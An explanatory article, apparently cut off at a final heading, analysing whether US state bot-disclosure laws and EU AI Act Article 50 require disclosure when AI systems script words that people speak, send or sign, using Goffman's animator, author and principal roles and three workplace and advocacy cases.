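# Disclosure duties when AI writes the words a human delivers

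## What is AI-scripted human speech?

AI-scripted speech is language that an AI system wrote, wholly or mainly, and that a person speaks, sends or signs as their own. Examples include an AI-generated speech that a politician delivers and a condolence note that a manager asks a chatbot to write and then signs. The audience is dealing with a real person but usually does not know where the words came from.

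Many AI transparency rules are designed for situations such as a chatbot that might pass for a person or a synthetic image that might pass for a photograph. Words that an AI writes and a person delivers don't fit either description well. Whether a rule applies to them can depend on who delivered the message, who checked it and who is responsible for it, which vary by setting.

### Three cases

In case A, a call-centre worker reads a sales pitch to a customer, line by line, from an agent-assist tool, which is software that follows a live conversation and suggests what a worker should say or type next. When the customer objects, the tool displays new lines and he reads those too.

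In case B, a salesperson at the same firm asks an AI system to draft an email to a client, then sends the draft under her own name.

In case C, an advocacy group uses an AI system to write letters about a bill. The group gives the letters to its supporters, who sign them and send them to a legislator.

The technology for case A is already on sale. The contact-centre software company Webex offers a feature that analyses live voice and text conversations and gives workers instant recommendations on "what to say or do". *Enterprise Sales Copilot* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the business software company Salesforce. The system transcribes the call, and a language model checks the last sixty seconds of transcript for a customer's question. The system then searches a product database, and the model turns the results into an answer of two to four sentences on the representative's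 screen. On 20 test questions about insurance, the system took 2.8 seconds on average to answer, while representatives who searched the same database by hand took 25 to 65 seconds.

So the text arrives fast enough to read aloud, but Qiu and colleagues measured speed and did not study whether representatives recite the answers word for word. Webex tells workers to review each suggestion carefully before using it. Neither source shows that most workers use these tools as in Case A, so it is best treated as an extreme example of what the tools allow.

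### Animator, author and principal

The word "speaker" covers three roles that one person usually fills at once. The sociologist Erving Goffman separated them in his essay *Footing* (1979), reprinted in *Forms of Talk* (1981). The animator utters the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to what is said. Someone who reads from a script can animate words he did not help write and express beliefs he does not hold.

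Goffman was writing about speech, so for an email or a letter, the closest equivalent to his animator is whoever sends or signs it. Extending the term this way gives the following results for the three cases.

| Case | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pitch read aloud | The worker | The AI system, within the firm's instructions | The firm |
| B: email to a client | The salesperson | The AI system for the wording; the salesperson for whatever she asked it to convey | The firm, and the salesperson whose name is on it |
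| C: letter to a legislator | The supporter | The AI system for the wording; the advocacy group for the position | The supporter, on the face of the letter |

The AI system does the author's job in every row, but it is never the principal. If the pitch in case A promises a refund, the customer will expect the firm to pay it. If a synthetic voice replaced the worker, the AI system would also become the animator, but the firm would still be the principal and nothing else about the call would change.

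Goffman's definition of an author contains two tasks, choosing the sentiments and choosing the words, and AI can take over one without the other. In case B, the salesperson may have decided to apologise for a late delivery and offer a discount, and used AI only for the phrasing. Or she may have typed "reply to this" and left the decision to apologise to the AI too, though the client receives the same email either way.

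Case C is the hardest to classify because it is unclear whether the supporter is the principal. A supporter who reads the letter and agrees with it is the principal, even though someone else supplied the words, much like a person who signs a petition. But a supporter who clicks "send" without reading the letter has lent their name to the group's position. The legislator cannot tell from the letter which of these happened.

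People do not normally author everything they say. Goffman warned that even in "fresh talk", the kind people make up as they go, they do not always speak their own words. *The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016) lists familiar arrangements in which speaker and source differ: actors have playwrights, newsreaders have teleprompters and politicians have speechwriters. (Whether AI drafting is morally any different from ordinary ghostwriting is a separate question.) Gillespie and Corti also noted that the fixed scripts in these arrangements cannot adapt to a live, two-way conversation, such as when someone asks an unexpected question.

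An agent-assist tool removes that limit, so case A departs further from older practice than case B or C does. Gillespie and Corti had already built an extreme version for their experiments, which they called an "echoborg". An echoborg is a person who covertly receives an AI system's words during a face-to-face conversation and repeats them aloud, contributing only a voice, a face and gestures. The worker in case A is close to being an echoborg if he never departs from the words on his screen.

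### The range of AI involvement

Researchers study all three cases as AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines this as communication between people in which a computational agent acts on a communicator's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve that person's goals. The definition excludes algorithms that rank posts in a news feed and conversations with assistants such as Siri or Alexa, which do not represent another person. It is still much broader than AI-scripted speech, since it includes autocorrect, automatic emoji and filters that change a face on a video call.

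Hancock and colleagues listed several dimensions along which such systems vary, of which magnitude and autonomy matter most here. Magnitude is how much AI changes a message, from correcting a spelling to writing an entirely new text. Autonomy is how much the system operates without the sender's supervision. Magnitude can be at its greatest while autonomy is very low, as when a salesperson reads a generated email three times before sending it unchanged.

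Spelling correction is at the bottom of the range, because the person has chosen the words and the software only corrects them. Suggested phrases come next, such as Gmail's short ready-made replies, which the sender can pick, change or ignore. With an edited draft, the system writes a full text and the person reworks it. With an approved draft, the person reads the text and sends it unchanged. Verbatim reading in real time is at the top of the range, because the person speaks each line as it arrives and has at most a few seconds to object.

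Clearly, the approved draft and the verbatim reading are AI-scripted speech and spelling correction is not. The edited draft may or may not be, depending on how much of the AI's wording remains. A person who takes a whole argument from a chatbot but writes it up in their own words is not delivering AI-scripted speech, even though the chatbot influenced the content more than it would have by polishing the person's own points.

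One person may work at several of these levels in a single day. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, and placed their views on a four-step scale: no AI, ideas or checking only, a draft that the teacher edits or reviews, and substantial or near-final assistance. Nine of the teachers accepted drafts or substantial help with lesson plans. None would let AI draft the learning objectives, and eleven kept the work of encouraging students for themselves. The sample is small, but the findings are a good reason to ask how much AI was involved in each message, because asking whether somebody "uses AI" would put all of these teachers' work in one category.

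The level also affects how writers feel about the text. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) summarises a study by Dhillon and colleagues (2024) that compared suggestions of different lengths. Sentence-length suggestions did not improve writing quality. Paragraph-length suggestions improved quality and productivity, but writers felt less ownership of the text and less satisfaction with it.

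With some tools, people land in the uncertain middle of the range between human and AI wording less often than one might expect. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a four-week experiment from early 2024 at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 new customer-service agents an AI assistant for text chats. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the agent could send with one click, copy and revise, or ignore. On average, agents sent a suggestion unedited in about 22% of their chats and an edited one in about 7%. Unedited sending grew more common over the four weeks, while editing stayed roughly level. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in online experiments with predictive text, where most participants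 let the tool generate either very little of their message or nearly all of it.

Both results come from tools that make it easy to accept suggestions, and someone who spends an hour trading revisions with a chatbot may well end up somewhere in between. The Alibaba figures also call for caution because the assistant worked mainly in the opening stage of a chat, and agents sent nearly twelve messages per chat on average. A customer could therefore receive one or two AI-scripted messages in a conversation that a person mostly wrote, and it would be unclear whether to call the whole conversation AI-scripted.

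### How common it is at work

*Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup survey results for the second quarter of 2026. Some 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs, and 51% of those users, or roughly a quarter of all US workers, used it for writing and editing. That is a rough upper bound on the share whose writing was AI-scripted, because it includes people who only used AI to tidy their own prose.

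Email is a large part of this use, at least in government work. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries. More than 70% of those with experience of generative AI used it to write emails. The respondents came from an online panel and do not represent the whole public workforce; people who join such panels may also be keener on technology than their colleagues.

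In the EU countries covered by the same survey, 65% of respondents had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said that their organisation had adopted AI. This finding is more directly relevant to case B. Workers seem to do much of this drafting on their own initiative, so an employer may not know which emails sent in its name started as AI drafts.

### Three kinds of disclosure

Disclosure can mean three different things here, and each responds to a different mistake that an audience might make.

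Interaction disclosure tells people that they are dealing with a machine, so that they do not mistake it for a human. In cases A, B and C, they are dealing with a human. If the worker in case A began the call by telling the customer that she was talking to an AI system, he would be misinforming her.

Authorship disclosure tells people that AI wrote the words, whoever delivers them. It addresses the mistaken belief that the person speaking or signing composed the message. Gillespie and Corti, following the psychologist Stanley Milgram, call the face-to-face version of this mistake the "cyranic illusion", after the play in which Cyrano de Bergerac woos a woman by speaking through a more handsome man. Hancock and colleagues expected the same mistake with written messages, because senders commonly do not disclose AI's involvement and recipients presumably assume that the sender wrote the text.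 Authorship disclosure is the one that fits all three cases, although Purcell and colleagues observed that current mandates do not seem to apply where AI merely mediates between people.

A machine-readable mark is a signal, attached to AI output or hidden in it, that software can read. It may be signed metadata, which accompanies a file, or a watermark, which is part of the content itself. In text, a watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice. The mark is meant to prevent false beliefs about where content came from, but it can do so only after a program has looked for it and shown someone the result. In Case A, metadata attached to the text on the worker's screen is lost when he reads the text aloud. A pattern in the words could in principle survive if he read them exactly, but the customer would need a transcript and the right detection software to find it.

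In Goffman's terms, interaction disclosure is about the animator and authorship disclosure is about the author. Neither identifies the principal, and audiences may care about the principal most. The participants whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed want to learn from a teacher's AI disclosure whether the teacher checked the material, which is a question about responsibility more than wording. A line in the salesperson's email saying "drafted with AI" would not tell her client whether she had checked it. In case C, a legislator who learns that a machine wrote the letter still does not know whether the constituent read it or agrees with it, and would not know this even if the advocacy group's staff had written the letter themselves.

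## Do US bot-disclosure laws cover human speakers?

US bot-disclosure laws generally do not cover a person who delivers words that an AI system wrote. Nearly all of them require interaction disclosure, which means a business must tell people when they are dealing with a machine. The customer in case A and the client in case B are dealing with a human, so the business usually has nothing to disclose. But states define "bot" differently, and some definitions are hard to apply when the human does little more than click a button.

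### California's bot law

California's law took effect in July 2019. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 17940* (2024), an online account is a bot if it is "automated" and no more than a small part of what it does or publishes is "the result of a person". The test looks at whether all or "substantially all" of its "actions or posts" lack a person behind them. "Online" means appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application, including social networks.

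California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot only if the user intends to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. The user must also be trying to encourage a commercial sale or purchase, or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

Case A is outside this law because a phone call is not an online account, and the worker making the call is not automated and has no artificial identity to hide. Moving the conversation to a chat window on the firm's website would meet the online-account requirement, but the other two reasons would still apply.

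Case B is a closer call, since AI may have written every word of the email. The email is "the result of a person" if that means a person caused it to be sent, as the salesperson did, but not if it means a person composed it. The first reading fits the text better, because the definition covers "actions" as well as posts and applies only to an "automated" account, and the salesperson's account does nothing until she acts. Private email is also unlikely to count as "public-facing". Even if a court disagreed on both points, the client would still be right to think a human had written to him, in the sense that she sent the message and stands behind it.

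In any case, an argument cannot rely much on the phrase "result of a person." According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025), an analysis of a bill to amend the law, the existing definition of "person" includes corporations. Read literally, the law treats posts by a company's fully automated chatbot as the result of a person, because the company is a person. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the law with almost nothing to regulate.

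### New Jersey and Maine

The New Jersey Legislature started from similar wording and made it stricter. Its bill as introduced, *Assembly, No. 4563*, required an intent to mislead and a deceptive purpose. The final text, *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019), requires neither. Anyone who uses a bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate, or to seek support for a candidate, party or public question, must disclose this at the outset. The penalty is $2,500 for a first offence and rises to $10,000 for the third and any later offence.

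The act also defines a bot differently, as an account whose actions or posts are all or substantially all "not directly generated by a live natural person". The word "natural" rules out the argument about corporations, and "generated" is closer to writing than California's "result" is. This makes New Jersey's law easier to stretch to AI-scripted speech than California's. For example, if AI writes every post on a salesperson's social-media account and she pastes each one in by hand, one could argue that no live person directly generated the posts.

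The main obstacle to that argument is that the account must be "automated", and hers is not. It is also unclear whether email counts as "online". New Jersey's definition of that term includes a "computer or mobile application", which the act defines as software that a person uses on a computer or mobile device. An email program fits that description, so email would count unless "public-facing", at the start of the list, applies to applications as well as websites.

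Maine's law has no automation requirement. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) applies to a chatbot "or any other computer technology" that someone uses to do business with a consumer. If the use may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are engaging with a human, the business must clearly notify them that they are not. The law does not require intent to deceive and is not limited to online channels.

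An agent-assist tool is plainly computer technology, and the worker in case A is plainly doing business. But the customer correctly thinks she is talking to a human. Maine's required notice that she is not would also be false, and the state's legislators presumably did not mean to require false notices.

### Utah and Colorado

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data, is designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer, and produces unscripted, human-like output "with limited or no human oversight". The oversight phrase also appeared in the Utah Legislature's earlier *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which the state repealed in 2025, and it remained after legislators amended the definitions again in 2026.

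A salesperson who reads and corrects an AI draft before sending it exercises more than limited oversight, so case B is probably outside the definition. Case A is less clear because the worker can refuse to read a line aloud but has only a few seconds to decide, and the chapter does not define "limited". A firm could also argue that its agent-assist tool is designed to advise a worker, not to converse with a consumer.

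Even if the tool qualifies, Utah requires a supplier in a consumer transaction to disclose it only when someone asks. One clause refers to a person asking "whether artificial intelligence is being used", which the customer in case A might well ask. But the next clause narrows the duty to a clear request to know whether the interaction is with a human or with AI. The required answer is that the person is interacting with generative AI "and not a human", which would be untrue because the worker is human. So he probably has no duty under this chapter to reveal the tool. If he answered "no" when the customer asked whether he was using AI, he would still be lying, and the chapter leaves other legal remedies in place.

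People in regulated occupations must tell a client, without being asked, when the client is having a "high-risk" interaction with generative AI. These include interactions where the system collects health or financial data, or gives personalised legal, medical or financial advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. The duty again depends on the client "interacting with" the system, so a licensed adviser who relays an AI system's advice in her own voice seems to fall outside it, even though the client may rely on the advice just as heavily.

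Utah also bars firms from defending a breach of its consumer-protection laws by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement, or that someone used it to further the breach. If the worker in case A reads out a false claim about a warranty, this rule is likely to matter more to the customer than the disclosure duty.

Colorado nearly imposed a broad disclosure duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Disclosure of an artificial intelligence system to consumer* (2026) would have applied from June 30, 2026 to AI systems intended to interact with consumers. The duty would have applied whether or not the system was involved in an important decision, according to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026). The state replaced the law in May 2026, after the AI company xAI challenged it in court.

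The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), regulates decisions rather than conversations. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. It excludes marketing, as well as tools that an individual uses solely to draft information for human review. Its duties begin on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), that xAI's lawsuit could delay them.

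Suppose an employer uses one AI system to rank job applicants and another to draft the rejection letters, which a manager signs. Under the new Colorado act, the employer must tell applicants about the ranking system, but not who or what wrote the letters.

### Companion and customer-service chatbots

Separate laws on companion chatbots place duties on the company that operates the chatbot. California requires such a company to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable user would otherwise think it was human. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a human, according to the privacy organisation EPIC. Colorado passed a law on chatbots and minors in 2026. Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, summarises it as covering privacy, sexual content, suicide prevention and parental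 controls. These laws are for people who talk to the software themselves. If a man secretly uses a companion chatbot to write messages to someone he met on a dating app, the person reading them is not the chatbot's user.

California's newest chatbot law is more relevant to case A. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on September 28, 2026, and it should take effect at the start of 2027, like most California laws signed this year. The text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*AB 1609*, 2026) applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It prohibits them from representing a chatbot used for customer service, which includes sales, as human, and it requires them to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

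When a customer asks for an agent, AB 1609 also requires the business to make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. The law defines an agent as a natural person who provides direct service or support, and it does not regulate where the agent's words come from. A business could therefore comply with the text of the law even if a customer gave up on its chatbot, asked for a person, and then heard that person read out answers from the same AI system.

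### Cases A and B under each law

The table applies the wording of each law to the phone call and the email. It assumes the client in case B is an ordinary consumer and leaves out telephone-sales and wiretap laws, which apply separately. The results are interpretations, and a court could disagree with the less certain ones.

| Law | Is there a "bot" or its equivalent? | Must someone risk mistaking a machine for a human? | Is the channel covered? | Result |
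|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | A: no. B: probably not, since a person sends the email | Yes, through the intent test; neither recipient is mistaken | A: no. B: doubtful | Neither covered |
| New Jersey | A: no. B: AI may "generate" the email, but the account is not automated | No | A: no. B: arguable | A not covered; B probably not |
| Maine | Yes, any "computer technology" counts | Yes; neither recipient is mistaken | Both | Neither covered |
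| Utah | A: unclear. B: probably not, if she reviews the draft | No, but ordinary sellers disclose only on request | Both | Probably neither covered |
| Colorado, from 2027 | No; the law covers tools that influence major decisions | No | Any channel, for those decisions only | Neither covered |
| California AB 1609, large firms | Probably not, since a person replies to the customer | Yes, for the disclosure duty; neither recipient is mistaken | A: yes. B: probably | Neither covered |

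### One-click approval

The case is harder if the worker in case A moves to text chat and approves every AI reply with one click. He never edits the replies, may be handling several chats at once, and after a while hardly reads what he approves. The customer gets almost exactly what a fully automated chatbot would have given her, though a human technically sent each message.

Under California's bot law, the firm would argue that each message is the result of a person because nothing is sent until the worker clicks. A prosecutor could reply that "substantially all" is a matter of degree, and that a click made without reading adds nothing to the message. The firm's argument is stronger, since people do not normally call an account "automated" if someone has to approve each post. The prosecutor would also need to prove intent. An internal memo showing that the firm hired clickers to avoid labelling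 its chatbot would help prove that it meant to mislead customers about the machine. But the law also requires knowing deception about the content of the message, and a sales pitch written by a chatbot can be accurate.

New Jersey's law gives a prosecutor a better case, because it has no intent test and the worker did not "directly generate" the replies in any ordinary sense. The definition refers to "actions or posts", so it may be enough that the machine wrote the posts, even if a person clicked to submit them. The word "automated" still weakens the prosecutor's case.

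In Maine, the outcome would depend on whether the customer is "engaging with a human being". A customer who could see the worker's screen might well say she was not. The statute sets no minimum amount of human involvement, so a court would have to decide how much is enough.

Utah's phrase "limited or no human oversight" describes one-click approval quite well, but an ordinary seller has to disclose only when asked. Suppose a customer asks, "Am I talking to a real person?" The AI system drafts "Yes, you are!" and the worker clicks "approve". The firm has broken the law if the law treats the system as the one interacting with the customer, but the answer is true if it treats the worker that way.

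AB 1609 is similarly unclear about workers who relay a chatbot's answers. It defines a chatbot as an AI system that provides "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and that a business uses for direct customer service. It does not mention automation or oversight. If the customer's questions go straight to the model and a worker clicks to send its answers, the system seems to fit. But the worker also fits the definition of a customer service agent, and the law has no rule for which definition applies when both describe the same chat.

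Instead of waiting for a click, the software could send each reply after five seconds unless the worker stops it. The messages would then go out without any human action, so the account would look automated under both California's and New Jersey's bot laws. But the worker might pay as much attention as before, or more, so the click is a poor measure of whether the customer is dealing with a person.

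Colorado's new act contains a more demanding standard that other legislatures could borrow. When someone asks for "meaningful human review" of a decision that went against them, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available evidence, and must not "default to the system output". The one-click worker would fail this test. However, the standard applies only to reconsidering decisions, and it would be burdensome to apply to every customer-service message.

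### How AB 410 would have changed California's definition

In 2025 California's legislators considered a bill, AB 410, that would have kept the bot law's existing prohibition and added a duty to disclose regardless of deceptive intent or commercial or electoral purpose. Under an early version, an automated account could also have counted as a bot if its posts "are the result of generative artificial intelligence". Because that test concerned who wrote the posts, it could have covered an account whose AI-written posts a human had chosen to publish, provided that the account still counted as automated.

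The campaign group Oakland Privacy objected to that wording for an unrelated reason. It feared that listing AI output separately from posts that do not result from a person would imply that an AI system might be a person. The bill's author agreed to change the definition and to limit the new duty to bots that operate autonomously. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the limit would exempt bots with "some form of human oversight", in line with a 2024 California law on AI-generated messages to patients.

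The amended bill, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), still defined a bot partly by who wrote its posts. A bot was an account or application that a reasonable person could believe was human and whose posts were substantially all generative AI outputs. But the bill placed the disclosure duty only on someone who "uses a bot to autonomously communicate with another". An account through which a worker sends only AI-written replies might therefore have counted as a bot without creating a duty to disclose. If courts had followed the committee's explanation, one human click per message would probably have been enough oversight to avoid the duty.

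The bill passed the Assembly and cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee 13–0, but it did not become law. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) cites unknown but "potentially significant" costs to the trial courts, because the bill would have created a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. The committee held the bill on August 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025), and BillTrack50 (2025) lists it as dead.

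### AI-written messages to government

A 2026 California law expressly deals with people who use AI to communicate, but only in their dealings with government. Governor Newsom signed the law, SB 1159, on September 30. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems are not "persons" under several state laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. The law also protects people who use AI for their "own engagement with a governmental agency", as long as the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a person. They do not have to disclose that they used AI.

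The law also prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person appeared before an agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the kind of incident legislators had in mind. In 2025, the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 apparently AI-generated comments opposing a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. When its staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the regulator and did not know about the messages.

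Suppose the advocacy group in case C sends its letters to a state agency. A supporter who reads an AI-written letter, agrees with it and signs it is using AI for their own engagement, which the law allows. A supporter who clicks "send" without reading is probably safe too, because a real person chose to submit the letter. But if the group submits a letter in the name of someone who never agreed to it, the group is falsely claiming that this person took part. In Goffman's terms, the law requires a real principal but does not restrict who or what the author is. It is less clear whether the prohibition covers letters to an individual legislator, as in the original case C, because it refers to a "governmental agency" without defining the term.

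Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, a group that campaigns for free speech and open government, opposed the bill. They argued that officials had no reliable way to tell whether AI was involved, and might have to question people who request records or submit comments. The Coalition also feared that an agency could ignore a request by declaring the requester to be an AI. Legislators responded to some of these objections by adding the protection for a person's own use of AI. They also let agencies check for AI with tools that California's content-marking law requires AI companies to provide. The committee described those tools as detecting AI-made audio, images and video, so they may not help much with a letter.

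## Does the EU AI Act cover human speakers?

The EU AI Act mostly does not cover human speakers, even when an AI system wrote every word they say. Its transparency rules, in Article 50, cover AI systems that interact with people, emotion recognition software, deep fakes and some published text. They do not cover a person reading a pitch to a customer or emailing a client. But the European rules address human review more directly than the US bot laws do, and fairly small changes to cases A, B and C would create a duty to disclose.

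### Who owes what

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and contains four duties. Two apply to providers, meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and Article 50(2) requires them to mark AI output in a machine-readable format.

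The other two duties fall on the deployer, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal non-professional use. Article 50(3) requires deployers who use certain systems on people, including systems that infer emotions, to tell those people. Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deep fakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the most detailed reading of these duties in its guidelines on Article 50, contained in the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

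The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026. According to the covering note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The guidelines' web page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), was last updated on 5 November and now describes them as adopted, with 23 language versions available. Article 50 itself has been binding since August.

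In case A, the software company that sells the agent-assist tool is the provider, and the call-centre firm is the deployer. If the firm built the tool itself, it is both. The worker is neither, because the European Commission does not treat employees who act under a company's instructions and control as separate deployers.

In Case B, it can be less clear who the deployer is. As Esnaashari and colleagues' survey suggested, many people use AI at work without their organisation having adopted it. Suppose the salesperson drafts her emails with a chatbot account that she pays for herself, without her firm's knowledge. The European Commission describes authority over an AI system as responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. Her firm made no such decision, so she may be the deployer herself, since she is using the chatbot for work. Who the deployer is makes no difference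 for an ordinary email, which nobody has to label, but it would matter if she used the same account to write a public article about consumer safety.

### What counts as direct interaction

Article 50(1) applies to AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with AI (ai-act-law.eu, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). The Commission breaks the quoted phrase into four conditions: the system must be an AI system, it must be intended to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with natural persons. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, also gives providers a four-condition test.

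For human speakers, the condition that matters is direct interaction with the AI. The European Commission excludes "indirect or mediated human interaction", in which AI output reaches someone who is not dealing with the system directly. Its examples include customer service representatives who "use AI assistance tools to help them communicate" and AI output that one person passes on to another. The FAQ in the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes direct interaction as the AI itself communicating with the person "rather than through a human intermediary".

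The customer-service example comes close to describing case A. The main doubt is over the word "help". A worker who reads a suggestion and then answers in his own words is getting help to communicate. A worker who recites every line is more like Gillespie and Corti's echoborg, and one could argue that the system is communicating through him rather than helping him communicate. However, the exclusion also covers AI output that another person passes on, which certainly includes the lines he recites.

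The European Commission's stated aims are broader than its exclusion. Its summary of the rules, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, states that people should know when they are "exposed to AI-generated content", as the customer in case A plainly is. A court that gave this aim a lot of weight might want to narrow the exclusion, but it would have trouble doing so because the word "directly" is in the Act itself and would mean very little if it covered a tool the customer never contacts.

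Article 50(1) applies to the chatbot the salesperson uses in case B, but it protects her, not her client. The provider must make sure she knows she is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In case A, the worker needs no such notice if he has had proper training and knows his prompts come from an AI system.

The client would gain protection if software sent the email. The European Commission expects AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as managing correspondence, to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Its example is an agent's email with an AI label at the top. So the same wording might reach the client with a label if the salesperson's agent sent it and without one if she sent it herself. Unlike a bare AI label, the agent's disclosure would also identify the principal, Goffman's term for the person or firm that the message commits.

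### Is reading aloud a proper review?

After setting out the exclusion for mediated interaction, the European Commission warns that firms must not use the "mere possibility for humans to intervene or review" to avoid disclosure. It adds that services mixing AI-generated responses with human-curated content must disclose which outputs are AI-generated, unless those outputs have been "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors".

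The worker in case A is clearly the main interlocutor, since the customer speaks to nobody else. Whether he "properly" reviews the lines he reads is much more doubtful. The Commission does not define that phrase, but it does define human review for a separate exemption for published text. That review must be a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, and cursory approval is not enough. It must also include at least fact-checking.

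A worker reading in real time could not meet that standard. The sales tool Qiu and colleagues tested was useful because it answered much faster than representatives could search the database by hand. A worker who checked each answer at the source would lose most of the time the tool saves and keep the customer waiting.

A lower standard would require only that the worker read the line, understood it and was free to refuse it. He would meet that standard if the line were an apology for a long wait, but he might not if it were a claim about what an insurance policy excludes, because he is relying on the tool for something he does not know.

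So reading aloud in real time is probably not a proper review, at least for factual claims, but case A probably does not need one. The review condition applies to services that mix AI responses with human ones, such as a chat window where a bot answers some messages and a person answers others. In case A the customer hears everything from the worker, and the exclusion for mediated interaction has no review condition.

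The condition matters more for the worker who moves to text chat and approves every AI reply with one click. The US laws handle this case badly because they depend on words like "automated" and "generated", which could be read either way. Under the Commission's approach, it is debatable whether the worker is the main interlocutor, because the customer's questions go to the model and he sends its replies almost unchanged, without properly reviewing them. The better reading is that the customer should be told which replies are AI-generated. Since a person would still be sending them, this would come close to authorship disclosure, which Article 50(1) otherwise does not require.

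The answer is even clearer if the software sends each reply after five seconds unless the worker stops it. The worker then has only the possibility of intervening, which the Commission warns about.

However, the duty binds only the provider. The legal-information site Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* stresses this but notes that deployers may have to cooperate for the disclosure to work. Suppose a software company sells a tool that shows drafts to workers and tells them to check each one carefully. A call-centre firm buys it and sets targets that leave workers two seconds per message. The software company can say that it designed the tool for human review, and the firm can say that Article 50(1) imposes no duty on deployers. If the firm had built the tool itself, it would be the provider and could not use this defence.

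### Published text and private correspondence

Article 50(4) comes closest to a general duty to disclose authorship, because it applies to text and depends on where the words came from. A deployer that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say so if AI generated or manipulated the text.

Each part of that description narrows the duty. The European Commission considers a text published if it is accessible to an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated potential readers, including paying subscribers. It does not count private correspondence, even if professional, or communications inside an organisation. The duty therefore does not cover the email in case B or a manager's AI-written message to 10,000 employees on the company's internal network.

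The text must also communicate knowledge, opinions or facts on a subject that merits public debate or scrutiny. The Commission's long list of such subjects includes politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety and economic developments. Most advertising copy falls outside the list, but the Commission's example of exempt advertising excludes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. An AI-written web page advertising a mattress as comfortable therefore needs no label, but one advertising it as a cure for back pain might.

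### The human-review exemption

Text that meets all these conditions is exempt from labelling if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and someone also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission sets a fairly high standard for the first part of the exemption. A reviewer must examine the substance and check the facts. An editor must have the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and must use it. Spelling checks, editorial policies that nobody applies and reviews by another AI system do not qualify. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies.

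Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission adds that the public should be able to easily find the name and contact details of the responsible person, organisation or office, for example in a website's terms or a magazine's list of staff. The text of the Act contains no mention of contact details or fact-checking, so a court might accept less.

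Some of the Commission's examples are entirely AI-generated, such as a storm or flood warning that a public official approves before a civil-protection agency sends it out. Residents can find out which agency is responsible, but nobody has to tell them that AI wrote the warning. In Goffman's terms, the exemption lets a deployer hide the author as long as the principal is identifiable and someone has checked the text. That is reasonable if readers mainly want accurate information and someone to hold to account. It does little for readers who care whether a person wrote the words, as they might with a newspaper column about grief.

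### Is a speech published text?

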